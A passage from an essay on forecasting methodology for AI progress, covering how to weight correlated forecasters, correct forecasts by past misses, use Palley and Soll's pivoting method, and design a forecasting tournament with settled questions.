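Few AI forecasters have that much shared history. The AI Digest's survey has ten settled questions, three of them yes-or-no questions about risk ratings, and the scores on its five tests tend to rise together. The sources' relative accuracy may also change. Armstrong cites a study of twelve American economic forecasting services in which the most accurate in 1971 tended to be among the less accurate in 1972. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists sudden changes in the process being forecast as another likely reason for unstable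 estimated weights, and AI has recently gone through such a change. Equal weights are therefore safer for most AI forecasts, unless one source is clearly much worse.

Several compromises need less data. Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore correlations and weight sources only by their accuracy. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, this gives weights of 0.69 and 0.31 and a variance of 1.20, which is lower than that of an equal average but higher than that of the better source alone. Armstrong suggests weights halfway between equal weights and those based on past accuracy. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes using the same correlation for every pair of experts, and reports that this beat the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with short histories.

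Longer records make it possible to model each person's skill and each question's difficulty. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) did this in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, using 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Their model gave more accurate pooled forecasts than similar models that treated people as independent, which were overconfident.

Choosing a team's members by their record can also make a large difference. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting programs with a team of professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 below. If the ten were chosen by their scores on these same questions, luck may account for part of their advantage over the full group.

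### Correcting a forecast by its past misses

Jørgensen advises basing ranges for software effort on recorded errors instead of judgment. Suppose that in 18 of a team's last 20 tasks, the work took between 0.8 and 1.9 times the estimate. For a new estimate of 100 hours, the team can give 80 to 190 hours as its 90% range. If its estimates tend to be too low, most of the range will lie above the new estimate.

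The same method works for test scores. On the four tests in the readers' survey that are scored as percentages, the median forecasts ranged from 7 points too high to 20 points too low. A new forecast of 60% would get a range of 53% to 80%. Four results are too few for a reliable 90% range, but forecasters can use them to check their own sense of uncertainty.

Moving the central forecast is riskier, because the correction helps only if the next miss is in the same direction. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, tried it on the monthly air travel data for 1953 from Bates and Granger's paper. The two original forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their equal average had 150. The average tended to miss in the same direction for several months in a row, so Liu and Vasnev added half of each month's miss to the next month's forecast. This lowered the mean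 squared error to 103, a bigger improvement than the original averaging.

The correction reduced the error in April but increased it in May. In March the pooled forecast was 21 units too low, so the April forecast went up by 10.5, which left it 9.5 too low instead of 20. The May forecast then went up by 10, but air travel was no longer exceeding the forecasts, so the May forecast was 13 too high instead of 3.

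Liu and Vasnev found that adding about half of the last error to the next forecast was also a good starting point for American economic forecasts. But the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, or when the latest known error was old. This is a problem for AI forecasting, because someone who forecasts a year ahead has to wait a year to learn the error.

In a small test using forecasts from Hypermind's crowd, shifting AI forecasts toward faster progress would have increased the total error. The crowd's first forecast for MATH was 37.6 points too low. Adding half of that error, about 19 points, to its forecasts for the following year would have changed a 14-point underestimate on MMLU into a 5-point overestimate. But the crowd's new forecast for MATH was already about right, and the correction would have made it about 19 points too high.

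Correcting the shared error would also have helped only slightly in the readers' survey. The readers' forecasts on the four percentage tests were 6.6 points too low on average. Even if someone had known this in advance and raised all four by 6.6 points, the average miss would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8. The correction would have improved the forecasts for cybersecurity and computer use but worsened those for software repairs and FrontierMath.

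Percentage points are also a poor unit for corrections. The expert panel's median for FrontierMath in 2026 was more than 60 points too low, and adding 60 points to the next forecast could easily push it above 100%. Correcting the forecast pace of progress avoids this problem. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for this.

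This correction moves the scenario's dates later, whereas correcting the panels' errors would move their dates earlier. A rule that moved every AI forecast earlier would have made *AI 2027* less accurate. Lifland had also adjusted a date from the scenario's timeline model. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown problems with it. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

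Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who then subtracted another year and a half, because many AI forecasts had been too late, would have arrived at about the beginning of 2027. By August, with more evidence, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Todd had changed his method by the end of 2025, so his average error before then is a poor guide to the error in his later forecasts.

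A change in the trend creates the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, which it attributes to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Suppose a forecaster expected the time horizon to double every year, but it doubled every six months. After two years, the forecast is too low by a factor of four. The forecaster then switches to the faster trend, and someone else multiplies the new forecast by four to correct the past error. If the faster trend continues, the corrected forecast will be four times too high. If progress returns to the older trend, it will be sixteen times too high after two more years.

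Past misses are therefore more useful for widening ranges than for moving dates. Moving dates is justified only if forecasters have repeatedly made the same error with the same method and still use that method.

### Asking forecasters to predict each other

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose a different method for correcting a pooled estimate, which doesn't require any past outcomes. They ask each person for their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's. The difference between the two can reveal how much of the group's information is shared.

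Suppose every member of a large panel has read the same report, which points to 2040 for a milestone. Each member also has private evidence, which points to 2032 on average, and gives it the same weight as the report. The average forecast is then 2036. The report accounts for half of that average, even if a thousand people each have separate evidence against it. Palley and Satopää (2023) describe this weakness of simple averages in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*.

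When members guess what the others will forecast, they know that everyone has read the report, but they don't know the others' private evidence. Their best guess is that this evidence points, on average, to the date they think most likely. The average guess about the others is therefore 2038, halfway between the report's date of 2040 and the average forecast of 2036. That guess is closer to the report than the forecasts are, which shows that the private evidence is pulling the panel away from the report.

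If F is the average forecast, G is the average guess about the others, and a is the weight that people give their private evidence, then:

date suggested by the private evidence = F + (F − G)/a

In the example this is 2036 − 2/0.5, or 2032. The organizers don't have to know a beforehand, because they can estimate it by comparing members. If one member's forecast is two years later than another's, the first member's guess about the others should be 2a years later than the second's.

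Palley and Soll call their method pivoting, and it significantly outperformed the simple average in several studies. Later methods use the same two questions. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) presents a method for forecasts that people make only once and without track records, as with most AI milestones. The method is meant to remove as much of the shared bias as possible without risking much larger errors than a simple average. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on AI milestones, and no method of this kind has been the most accurate on every set of questions.

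The method also depends on people guessing each other's estimates well. In the example, if the panel's average guess about the others is off by one year, the result is off by two. People who assume that everyone thinks as they do will give the same answer to both questions, and the method will then correct nothing. This could happen with AI researchers, 44% of whom told AI Impacts that their view of the date did not differ much from the typical researcher's.

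Pivoting also can't correct an error that is in both the shared and the private evidence. If the twenty web professionals had expected their colleagues to give estimates similar to their own, the method would hardly have changed their average, which was less than half the actual hours. If AI forecasters all overlook the same reason for faster progress, guessing each other's dates won't reveal it.

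### What a better tournament would measure

Weighting forecasts, correcting them and looking for errors in opposite directions all require more forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones and monitoring more often than once a year. Questions that settle in six to twenty-four months seem best suited to these purposes. When a question settles within a few weeks, a forecaster can do well by repeating the current figure, and questions that take five years give too little feedback to improve the next forecast.

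The table shows how many questions organizers would need to measure one error correlation. The calculations assume that the measured correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.6, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that the questions are independent. The last column gives the effective number of sources that a very large group with such correlations could reach.

| Settled questions | Plausible range for the true correlation (95%) | Most the group could be worth |
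|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | From 1.1 sources to no limit |
| 40 | 0.35 to 0.77 | 1.3 to 2.8 sources |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 2.2 sources |

Ten questions are too few to rule out that the two forecasters err independently. Forty would be enough to show that they share a good deal of error, but only if the questions don't all depend on the same surprise. The organizers should therefore ask about subjects such as revenue, chip supply, electricity use and employment as well as test scores, and spread the questions over several rounds.

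The same people would also have to answer the same questions in each round, because nobody can calculate a correlation from forecasters who answered different ones. For each question, the organizers would need to record:

- each person's median and range, before they see anyone else's forecast
- their guess at the group's average, as a clearly separate question
- the starting figure, trend and main sources they used
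- any later changes, with dates
- the outcome, measured in a way that the organizers fixed in advance.

The AI Digest's survey shows why the starting figures and reasons matter. Its organizers updated the record for software repairs several weeks after the survey opened, so some people reasoned from 55% and others from 72%. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, as the question intended, and two clearly meant the total for the year. The other 22 explanations were too vague to tell. A few forecasts for the test of machine-learning research exceeded the highest score Epoch AI thinks possible. With better records, the organizers could separate misreadings and outdated figures from real disagreements about the pace of AI.

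The organizers need to take the same care in measuring outcomes. Some readers forecast a low score in cybersecurity because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones. If the organizers paid an independent group to run the leading models on a fixed date, forecasters would have to predict only what AI can do, not what companies will choose to report.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could be a good place to start, since Murphy and colleagues already survey experts, superforecasters and the public every month. But even a well-run tournament that asked twenty one-year questions every six months, starting in January 2027, would not have 100 outcomes until January 2030. With six-month questions it would have 40 by January 2028, but most of the dates that the AI Futures Project's six methods gave for a superhuman AI researcher would have passed by then.
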